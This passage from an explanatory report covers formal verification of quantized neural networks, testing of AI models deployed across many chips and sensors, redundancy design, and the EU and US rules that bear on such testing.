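| 64 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 64 | 4 | 55 | 100 |
| 100 | 1 | 84 | 100 |
| 100 | 4 | 0 | 81 |
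| 64 and 32, in two layers | 1 | 42 | 98 |
| 64 and 32, in two layers | 4 | 0 | 20 |

On the 64-neuron network at a radius of 4, QVIP took 11 seconds in total for the checks that took the logic solver 4,800 seconds. Adding a second layer of 32 neurons made the checks much harder for both tools.

The table also gives reason to doubt the reported size of Henzinger and colleagues' own network. They report that it has both layers and 52,650 parameters, but Zhang and colleagues, who reused it, list only the 64-neuron layer. The logic solver's poor results on the two-layer network make the smaller size more plausible.

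QVIP can handle radii of up to 30, but its slowest checks are near the smallest radius at which an adversarial example exists. On the two-layer 6-bit network, using 28 threads, it completed 96% of checks at a radius of 2, 4% at 6 and 75% at 30. It can often prove robustness quickly at small radii and find an adversarial example quickly at large ones.

### Interval bounds carried through the layers

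A faster method tracks only the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, write each input's range as a centre μ and a half-width ρ. The range of a neuron's weighted sum is then

centre = Σ wᵢμᵢ + b

half-width = Σ |wᵢ|ρᵢ

The tool rounds and clips both ends of the range and passes them to the next layer. Rounding and clipping never reverse the order of two numbers, so the true value stays inside the range. The network is robust if the correct class's lowest possible score is higher than every other class's highest possible score.

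In the two-neuron example, the original weights give A a range from 0 to 0.16 and B a range from −0.25 to −0.11. These ranges don't overlap, which proves robustness. With rounded weights, A ranges from −0.08 to 0.08 and B from −0.17 to −0.03, so the ranges overlap.

An adversarial example exists in that case, but the ranges can also overlap when none exists, because A's lowest score and B's highest may require different inputs. Lechner and colleagues search any inconclusive region with PGD, the gradient attack. If the attack finds nothing, they split the region in two and calculate new ranges for each half. The process always ends, because an integer image has a finite number of neighbours, but it could take far too long, so they stopped after 20 seconds per image. The whole calculation can run on a graphics processor, which makes it practical for larger networks.

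### Training a network to be provable

Interval ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so they may prove little about a network that wasn't trained to account for them. Certified training adds the overlap between the ranges to the training error. The developer starts with a perturbation radius of zero and slowly increases it, using the straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the rounding step.

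Lechner and colleagues trained 8-bit convolutional networks on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothing. The table compares the certified accuracy (%) of these networks with that of the earlier 6-bit networks that Henzinger and colleagues checked.

| Images and method | No change | Radius 1 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logic solver | 97.1 | 99 | 53 |
| Digits, certified training | 99.2 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
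| Clothing, logic solver | 85.6 | 76 | 36 |
| Clothing, certified training | 86.3 | 80.0 | 59.8 |

The 99% exceeds the clean accuracy because it comes from a small sample of the test images. Much of the gap at a radius of 4 comes from checks that the logic solver didn't finish, not from images it showed to be vulnerable. Splitting regions reduced the share of undecided clothing images at a radius of 4 only from 19.2% to 18.5%, so most of the gain in the new results came from the training.

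The method worked badly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs. One setting produced a network with 83.1% accuracy on clean images but no certified robustness. Another produced a network with 34.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 1, but only 39.6% accuracy on clean images.

Lechner and colleagues trace the problem to the limited range of integer formats. Suppose a layer can store values up to 5.1 and its calculated upper bound is 9. Clipping reduces the bound to 5.1, and it stays there if the weights change slightly. The gradient is therefore zero, so training can't use it to improve the bound. They suggest adjusting the quantization range to fit the bounds as well as the ordinary activations.

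### How hard is the problem in theory?

Checking whether a full-precision network has adversarial examples, in exact arithmetic, is NP-complete. A computer can quickly confirm a proposed adversarial example, but no known method can always quickly find one or show that none exist.

Henzinger and colleagues proved that checking a quantized network against a bit-vector specification, which can set conditions on individual bits of the output, is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers generally believe that its hardest problems are harder than NP-complete ones, so the theorem seemed to explain why tools for quantized networks lagged behind.

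Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, show that the theorem applies only when the tool receives an unquantized network and, separately, the number of bits to use. A short number can then specify an enormous bit-width. The hardness proof translates logical formulas into networks, and a formula with 40 "for all" variables needs numbers 2⁴⁰ bits long, which is over a trillion.

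Alsmann and colleagues prove that verifying an already quantized network is NP-complete, even with bit-vector specifications. Local robustness doesn't need such specifications, because comparing the correct class's score with another class's is a linear condition. The PSPACE result therefore doesn't show that an 8-bit network is fundamentally harder to check than the network it was quantized from.

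Exact checks on quantized networks are still slow. The ReLU function has two linear pieces, and solvers for full-precision networks make use of this. In an 8-bit neuron, rounding replaces the two pieces with up to 256 flat steps, and a solver may have to consider many of these steps.

### Do more bits make a network more robust?

The robustness of a quantized network cannot always be proved. In 2020, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner found no steady trend in the robustness of networks quantized after training. According to Zhang and colleagues, a network could gain or lose robustness as the number of bits increased. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) concludes that narrower formats can work, but developers must verify them before deployment.

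QVIP's tests on networks trained with quantization-aware training showed a clearer trend. Networks with more bits were generally robust on more images, although those with 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits all recognised about 97% of handwritten digits. For the 64-neuron network, the largest radius without an adversarial example averaged 5 brightness steps at 4 bits and 9 at 6 bits. The size of this difference is uncertain because the averages leave out the images that QVIP couldn't finish within two hours (41 of 100 at 4 bits and 32 of 100 at 6 bits).

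This trend is compatible with attack studies in which INT8 models looked more robust than their originals, because an attack can fail when rounding hides the gradient. A complete verifier, given enough time, will find an adversarial example if one exists. QVIP also compared quantized networks with each other, not with a full-precision original. Its results are consistent with an INT8 model being no more robust than the original but harder to attack directly.

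### Bounding the difference between two networks

Another approach is to prove a quantization error bound, which limits how much any class's score can differ between the full-precision and quantized networks for any input in a region. If the full-precision network scores the correct class above every other class by more than twice this bound throughout the region, the quantized network must also choose the correct class.

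In the two-neuron example, A leads by at least 0.11, so an error bound of 0.05 on each score would be enough to prove that A stays ahead. The actual errors reach 0.088 and push the two scores in opposite directions, so the proof fails.

Calculating each network's output range separately gives a loose error bound. If both scores range from 0 to 1, subtracting the ranges allows a difference of up to 1, even if the scores are nearly identical for every input. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) instead bounds the difference directly, layer by layer. If this can't prove the required bound, it describes both networks in one set of linear constraints and passes them to a solver.

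QEBVerif was tested on networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons, for recognising digits and for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The error ranges it calculated became narrower as the number of bits rose from 4 to 10. For classifiers, however, it bounds only the score of the predicted class. To prove that the answer stays the same, a developer would also have to bound the other scores.

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) applies zonotopes to quantization error. Zonotopes are geometric shapes that can represent how several values vary together, which separate intervals can't do.

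### Proofs against flipped bits

Verification can also treat the weights as uncertain. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, a tool that checks whether flipping a small number of bits could change the network's answer for any input in a given region.

A 4-bit weight of −1 is stored as 1111, and flipping one bit can turn it into 7, −5, −3 or −2. The tool replaces the weight with a range that covers these values and carries the resulting bounds through the network. The range from −5 to 7 also includes values that no single flip can produce, such as 4, so the tool can divide it into smaller ranges for a more precise result. If the bounds still don't prove robustness, the tool uses an exact solver.

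BFAVerifier proved most of the networks in its benchmark safe from the bit flips it covered. The tests used networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and 4- to 8-bit weights, and allowed 1 to 4 flipped bits. The bounding step was up to 30 times faster than checking each possible flip separately.

BFAVerifier assumes by default that an attacker can alter only one parameter, but DeepHammer, which used Rowhammer on real computers, flipped 2 to 24 bits. BFAVerifier also models biases with the same few bits as the weights, so its proofs don't cover the 32-bit biases that make many INT8 models vulnerable.

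The largest count reported for these solver-based tools, 5,120 hidden neurons, is still small for image recognition. A single convolution that produces 16 channels on a 32-by-32 grid has 16,384 neurons but may have only a few hundred weights. A model can therefore fit on a microcontroller and still be too large for an exact proof.

### When the chip rounds differently

A proof applies only to the arithmetic that the tool modelled. Henzinger and colleagues' formulas round down, while QVIP's round to the nearest integer, so a value of 40.9 becomes 40 in one and 41 in the other. The two tools could give opposite results for the same weights, and both could be correct for the arithmetic they model.

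Neither model matches a typical INT8 kernel. Both rescale by powers of two and store biases in few bits, while common kernels use multipliers that aren't restricted to powers of two and 32-bit biases. Shin's tests showed that chips can produce different outputs even when they load the same INT8 file, so a proof for one kernel may not hold for another.

Floating-point arithmetic creates a larger gap, because the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that change their behaviour according to the device's precision or order of addition. One recognised 98% of handwritten digits in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.1% in 32-bit. Each of the ten verifier set-ups they tested wrongly approved some of these networks. The verifiers bound the result in exact arithmetic, which can differ from the result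 on the device.

This gap may also affect BFAVerifier, which assumes floating-point arithmetic and builds on DeepPoly, one of the verifiers that failed. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the gap for proofs based on Lipschitz constants.

Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as a possible solution, because its rounding error has a known limit. Integer sums are also the same in any order if no total overflows, so the tool mainly has to match how the chip rescales, rounds and clips. If the exact rule is unknown, a developer could widen every neuron's range by one integer step in each direction after rescaling. The proof would cover any kernel that never differs from the tool's model by more than one step at that point, but the tool would prove fewer images robust because the ranges are wider.

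## What should be required of a critical system whose model runs on many kinds of device?

For a critical task, a developer should test each device's full combination of quantized model, quantizer, compiler, chip and sensor. Testing the full-precision model can reveal a bad design early, but it isn't enough to approve the versions made from it, because every later stage can change the answers.

### The unit of testing

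Each such combination is a configuration. Pitchai Muthu (2026), in *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models*, makes a similar case for factory equipment and adds the board support package, the software that starts a board and connects it to its sensors. A change to a camera driver in this package can alter every picture the model receives. The paper proposes four checks, in this order:

1. The board starts reliably, and engineers can inspect it when it fails.
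2. The camera, microphone and other connections deliver valid data.
3. The model runs on the intended accelerator.
4. The device works under sustained load and recovers from faults in the field.

The order is sensible because a fault at an early stage makes later results hard to interpret. For example, a low accuracy score could come from the quantizer or from a badly configured camera. Pitchai Muthu, who works for the hardware maker Advantech, draws on manufacturers' documents and earlier research and reports no new measurements.

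The test also has to measure timing. Shin ran the object detector DETR on DEEPX's NPU, where it kept its accuracy, so it would have passed a test that measured only accuracy. But the compiler had left most of the network on the main processor, and each image took 1.04 seconds. A car at 32 metres per second would travel 33 metres in that time. On a Jetson board, DETR took 13 milliseconds on the graphics processor and 399 milliseconds on the low-power accelerator, which had to send much of the work back to the graphics processor.

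### Choosing among 60 configurations

Suppose a company offers a model at 3 bit-widths, uses 5 toolchains (each a quantizer and compiler for one chip) and buys 4 kinds of sensor. That makes 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 configurations.

The company can first remove the configurations it will never sell. If two of the toolchains support only one bit-width each, the model has 3 × 3 + 2 = 11 versions rather than 15, and there are 44 configurations rather than 60.

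Engineers can also avoid repeating the fieldwork by recording the same scenes with all four sensors and replaying the recordings through every version of the model. This still covers all 60 configurations but needs only four sets of recordings, and a program can run the comparisons overnight. Some tests still have to use the complete device, because replayed data can't reveal a driver that drops frames or a chip that slows down when hot.

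If the company can't run 60 long tests on complete devices, it can choose 20 that include every pair of options at least once. The table shows one such set, with the bit-width to test for each combination of toolchain and sensor.

| Toolchain | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Sensor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
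| E | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 |

These tests would catch a fault that occurs whenever toolchain B is used with sensor 3, but not one that also requires 8-bit weights, because they cover that pair only with 4-bit weights. For a critical task, the 20 configurations should therefore undergo the long heat and endurance tests, while every configuration on sale should still get the replayed recordings and a short test on a real device.

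The number of test inputs also matters. If a configuration handles n independent inputs without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 inputs per configuration, or 180,000 runs for all 60 configurations. At 10 runs per second, this takes only five hours. Collecting 3,000 independent inputs is harder, because 3,000 frames from a single drive show much the same road, weather and light.

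Testing on a small or unrepresentative sample can also misstate the effect of quantization. In Shin's tests, accuracy was on average 9.8 percentage points higher on a set of 1,000 ImageNet pictures than on the full set of 50,000. For three quantized models, accuracy also changed in the opposite direction on the smaller set.

### Averages and the weakest device

Suppose that 90% of a company's devices fail on 2% of inputs and the other 10% fail on 20%. The average failure rate is

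0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

The fleet as a whole would meet a 5% limit. But in a fleet of one million cameras, 100,000 would miss one person in five, and this tenth of the fleet would cause more than half of the failures.

The average can even improve while the weakest devices get worse. If an update lowers the first group's failure rate to 1% and raises the second's to 25%, the average falls from 3.8% to 3.4%. A company that watches only the average would release this update to every device.

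The limit should therefore apply to each configuration separately. Some customers will receive the weakest configuration even if the average is good, and an attacker can look for it. The limit should also apply separately to each condition of use. A security camera that fails on 2% of inputs overall may fail on far more at night, when people rely on it most.

Setting the limit this way creates a statistical problem, because the worst of many results is partly due to bad luck. If all 60 configurations had a true failure rate of 2% and the company tested each on 1,000 separate inputs, the worst would typically show about 3%. The company should retest the worst performers on new inputs before it redesigns or withdraws them, but it shouldn't keep repeating the test until the result is good enough.

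### Two computers that disagree

Some vehicles run two computers on the same task and compare the answers, so that a disagreement can reveal a fault. Shin points out that this assumes two healthy computers agree, which INT8 models on different kernels may not do. If they disagree on 4% of inputs, close to the rate Shin measured, and process 10 frames per second, the number of disagreements per hour is

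0.04 × 10 × 3,600 = 1,440

This is one disagreement every two and a half seconds. A car that stopped for each one would be unusable, but the comparison is useful only if the car responds to some of them.

The rate on real video could be quite different, because Shin used separate photographs from ImageNet. Its 1,000 classes include many similar ones, such as related dog breeds, and a disagreement between two breeds wouldn't affect braking. Many frames in a drive are also easy to classify. But a distant pedestrian looks small and is hard to identify at first, so one computer may recognise the person a frame or two before the other. Disagreements would then be most common when correct recognition matters most for safety.

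Neighbouring frames are also alike, so disagreements come in runs. A car could be set to react only when the computers disagree for three frames in a row. If each frame were independent, this would happen about twice an hour. If a disagreement has an 80% chance of continuing into the next frame, the same 1,440 frames form 288 runs, and 184 of them last at least three frames. The rule also delays the reaction by 0.3 seconds at 10 frames per second, and a car moving at 32 metres per second travels about 10 metres in that time. A developer has to measure the length of these runs on real drives before choosing the rule.

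Comparing scores works better than comparing final answers. Suppose each computer reports a person when its score exceeds 0.50. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 give different answers, but the gap is small enough to come from rounding. Scores of 0.51 and 0.02 suggest a fault. The developer can measure the normal gap between two healthy computers and set the alarm threshold above it. Some faults would cause gaps too small to trigger the alarm, so the developer also has to check which ones.

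When the computers still disagree, the system needs a rule for deciding what to do. The table shows results assuming that each computer misses 2% of obstacles, raises a false alarm on 1% of clear frames, and makes errors independently of the others.

| Rule | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One computer | 2% | 1% |
| Brake if either sees an obstacle | 0.04% | 1.99% |
| Brake if both see an obstacle | 3.96% | 0.01% |

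Braking when either computer sees an obstacle looks much safer, but unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision. A gentler response, such as slowing down until the answers match, could reduce that risk.

Two computers that run the same model don't make independent errors. The two Jetson processors in Shin's tests were each wrong on about a quarter of images but disagreed on only 3.9%, so both must have been wrong on at least 22%, compared with 6% if their errors had been independent. A second computer with the same model protects against a broken chip but does little about mistakes in the model. A third wouldn't help much either, because if two of the three share a kernel, they will outvote the third whenever the kernels give different results.

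Hardware faults and model mistakes are better handled separately. Two identical computers running the same integer kernel should produce the same numbers, so any difference indicates a hardware fault, though this comparison would miss a fault that affects both in the same way. A different kind of system, such as a radar with a simple braking rule, can guard against mistakes that both copies of the model share. This costs more than running the model on two chips the car already has, but it is clear what a disagreement in each comparison means.

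### One platform or many

A company can also choose how much its devices differ. Variety can stop one fault from reaching every device, but only if the fault depends on something that differs between them.

| Problem | Does variety among devices help? |
|---|---|
| Flaw learned in training | No, every version inherits it |
| Altered inputs | Little, if the versions are conversions of one network |
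| Faulty or malicious quantizer or compiler | Yes, because only the devices that use it are affected |
| Backdoor hidden in the original model | Sometimes, depending on the model and quantizer |
| Theft of the model | No, because a thief can choose the least protected device |

Dardini and colleagues call variety among quantizers a partial defence against hidden backdoors. They distinguish an outsider, who has to guess which quantizer the company uses, from an insider, who knows. Variety makes the outsider's guess harder, but an insider can build the backdoor for the quantizer on the most important devices.

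Even when variety works, it doesn't necessarily reduce the expected harm. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of working on any given version, and a fleet has either one version or five equally common versions with independent weaknesses.

| | One version | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of devices affected | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that every device is affected | 50% | 3% |
| Chance that some devices are affected | 50% | 97% |

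Variety among devices replaces an even chance that all of them fail with a near certainty that some, but not all, will fail. This helps when simultaneous failure is especially harmful. For example, if every robotaxi in a city stops at once, the cars can block the streets and each other. Variety is less useful for devices such as seizure monitors, where each failure harms one patient and the total harm depends mainly on how many fail.

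Supporting many configurations also spreads testing more thinly. If 60,000 independent test inputs produced no failures, a company with one configuration could show a failure rate below 0.005%. Dividing the inputs among 60 configurations leaves 1,000 for each, enough to show only a rate below 0.3%. Replaying the same scenes on all 60 avoids some of this loss, but tests on complete devices must still be repeated for each configuration. Each fix also has to go through every toolchain, so some owners wait longer for it.

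With a single platform, by contrast, one bad driver or compiler release can reach every customer, and the company depends on one chip supplier. For most critical products, two or three platforms with different chips and software are a reasonable compromise if the company can test each one fully. Sixty configurations that resulted from purchasing decisions offer much less protection than one might expect from so many, because they probably share the same original model.

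### What current rules require

None of the EU laws below explicitly requires developers to test the quantized model on its target chip. The vehicle standard ISO 26262 and US medical device rules come closer, because they call for testing in the target environment or on representative products.

| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 | Closest requirement to a test on the target chip |
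|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | High-risk duties begin in December 2027 and August 2028 | Testing before sale, and a description of the hardware |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most connected products, but not cars or medical devices | Reporting duties apply, most others begin in December 2027 | None specific to models |
| ISO 26262 | Electronic safety systems in road vehicles | Voluntary standard | Testing embedded software in its target environment |
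| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Voluntary specification | Evidence that the AI system meets its safety requirements |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in any industry | Report without requirements | None |
| US medical device rules | Medical devices, including those with AI | In force | Validation on production units or their equivalents |

High-risk systems under the **EU AI Act** include AI safety components in regulated products and AI for certain listed uses, such as some kinds of biometric identification. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level and perform consistently throughout their life. They need measures against adversarial examples where appropriate, and redundancy or a fail-safe plan may help make them robust. The provider must also state the accuracy in the instructions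 for use. The article doesn't specify whether one figure can cover all devices, but the 3.8% average shows why it shouldn't.

The requirements in Article 15 of the EU AI Act could cover quantization and the target chip, though the article mentions neither. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) traces unintended changes in a model's output to factors that affect the model, its input or its training data. Such factors could include quantization, which changes the model, and a different sensor, which changes the input.

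Two other parts of the Act come closer to requiring tests on the device. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must test high-risk systems before sale, using measures and probability thresholds set in advance. The Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the technical documents must contain, including the intended hardware, firmware versions, any third-party tools and signed test reports. A provider that sells only a quantized version would struggle to defend testing only the original model. But it could test the quantized version on one chip and argue that the result also holds for the other four, which the Act doesn't clearly rule out.

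These duties are not yet in force. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the supporting standards, on quality management. A rule about testing each configuration would fit naturally in the unpublished standards.

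The Act mostly does not cover cars. The amendment leaves them to vehicle law, which is to include corresponding requirements "in due course". It also moves machinery, which can include industrial robots, to a similar arrangement, and new safety rules are due to apply by 2 August 2028. A company that puts one model in a camera, a robot and a car may therefore have to satisfy three sets of rules.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products such as security cameras and smart doorbells. According to the opening of its text on EUR-Lex, widespread vulnerabilities and "insufficient and inconsistent" security updates cause much of the cost of poor security. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, for an exploited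 vulnerability, a final report within 14 days of a correction becoming available.

The copy of the Act on Springlex (2024) defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A camera's susceptibility to a printed pattern that hides burglars would arguably qualify. A tendency to miss people in dark raincoats is harder to classify, because no attacker is involved unless someone wears a raincoat to avoid detection. A manufacturer could therefore comply with the Act and still leave a serious fault in the model uncorrected.

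**Vehicle and industrial standards.** ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronic systems. It calls for testing embedded software in its target environment and for developers to justify their confidence in software tools whose errors could affect safety, which would include a quantizer. But the standard predates most current uses of neural networks in cars, and a network can miss a pedestrian even when the software runs as written.

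ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses this gap by covering wrong or inadequate outputs from the AI as well as systematic errors and random hardware faults. It calls for an argument, backed by evidence, that the AI is safe enough. A convincing argument would have to cover quantization, because the car runs the quantized model. ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, describes methods and risks for any industry. It includes the use of a conventional safety function to protect people from equipment that an AI controls, as in the example of a radar with a simple braking rule.

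**US medical devices.** Since February 2026, US quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to validate a design on representative products, such as early production units or their equivalents. This is close to the test proposed here, although it is debatable whether two chips running the same file count as equivalents. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also issued non-binding guidance on AI. A draft from January 2025 recommends describing the model and validating its performance, including in different groups of patients. Final guidance from December 2024 lets a manufacturer seek advance approval for planned changes and the tests for each. A manufacturer might use this process to specify the tests for a requantized model.

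All of these rules would be better if they also required manufacturers to report the failure rate, the response time and the version of every tool for each configuration they sell, and to give a reason for not testing any configuration in full. An inspector could then choose a device at random and repeat the test.

### Fleets that stay in service for years

The number of configurations grows as a fleet ages. If a company changes its hardware once a year and each device lasts 12 years, 12 hardware versions will eventually be in use, and every model update has to work on all of them. Pitchai Muthu cites research finding that embedded devices in systems that must be highly reliable can be more than five years old, and argues that mixed hardware is normal in industrial fleets.

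To keep testing old devices, the company therefore has to keep working samples of each one, along with the original compiler, its settings and the sample data used to set the quantization ranges. A newer compiler may produce different integers from the same weights, so rebuilding an old version with new tools creates a new configuration. When the supplier stops making a chip, the company should buy enough spares to continue testing until the last device is out of service.

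The device can also test itself at startup by running a few stored inputs and comparing the results with the exact expected outputs, since integer arithmetic should give the same result every time. A colour image of 96 by 96 pixels takes about 28 KB, so three would use 83 KB of a microcontroller's 1 MB of flash. A short program can generate artificial inputs instead, leaving only a few bytes of expected results to store. The test would reveal many changes to the weights, or a different kernel. It wouldn't detect a scratched lens, which requires a check on real images, such as comparing their current sharpness with the sharpness at installation.

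The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to support a connected product for at least five years, or for its expected time in use if that is shorter (*Support period*, a guide to the Act).

*Support period* adds that manufacturers must consider how long users reasonably expect the product to last, so five years may be too short for a camera that people keep for ten. *Chapter II*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the provisions, states that each security update must remain available for at least 10 years after release, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer.

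Under the AI Act amendment on EUR-Lex, a company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new duties begin can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A camera first sold in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale under the old rules in 2032. The amendment doesn't say whether requantizing the model for a replacement chip is a significant change. It should count as one if the new version produces different outputs on safety-critical inputs. Otherwise, a company could replace the chip, the compiler and every stored integer and still treat the product as unchanged. A company might also put off a worthwhile improvement to avoid triggering the full duties.

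Devices that can't receive updates need stricter limits from the start, because the developer can't fix their models later. The manufacturer should test them with a larger safety margin and give them a fixed retirement date, as smoke alarms have. It should also avoid making them the only protection against serious harm. A forest-fire sensor that can't be updated could still be useful if other kinds of detector cover the same area and may detect a fire that its model misses. If a serious flaw appears later, the only complete remedy is to replace the device, so the manufacturer should plan and fund replacements before selling the first one.
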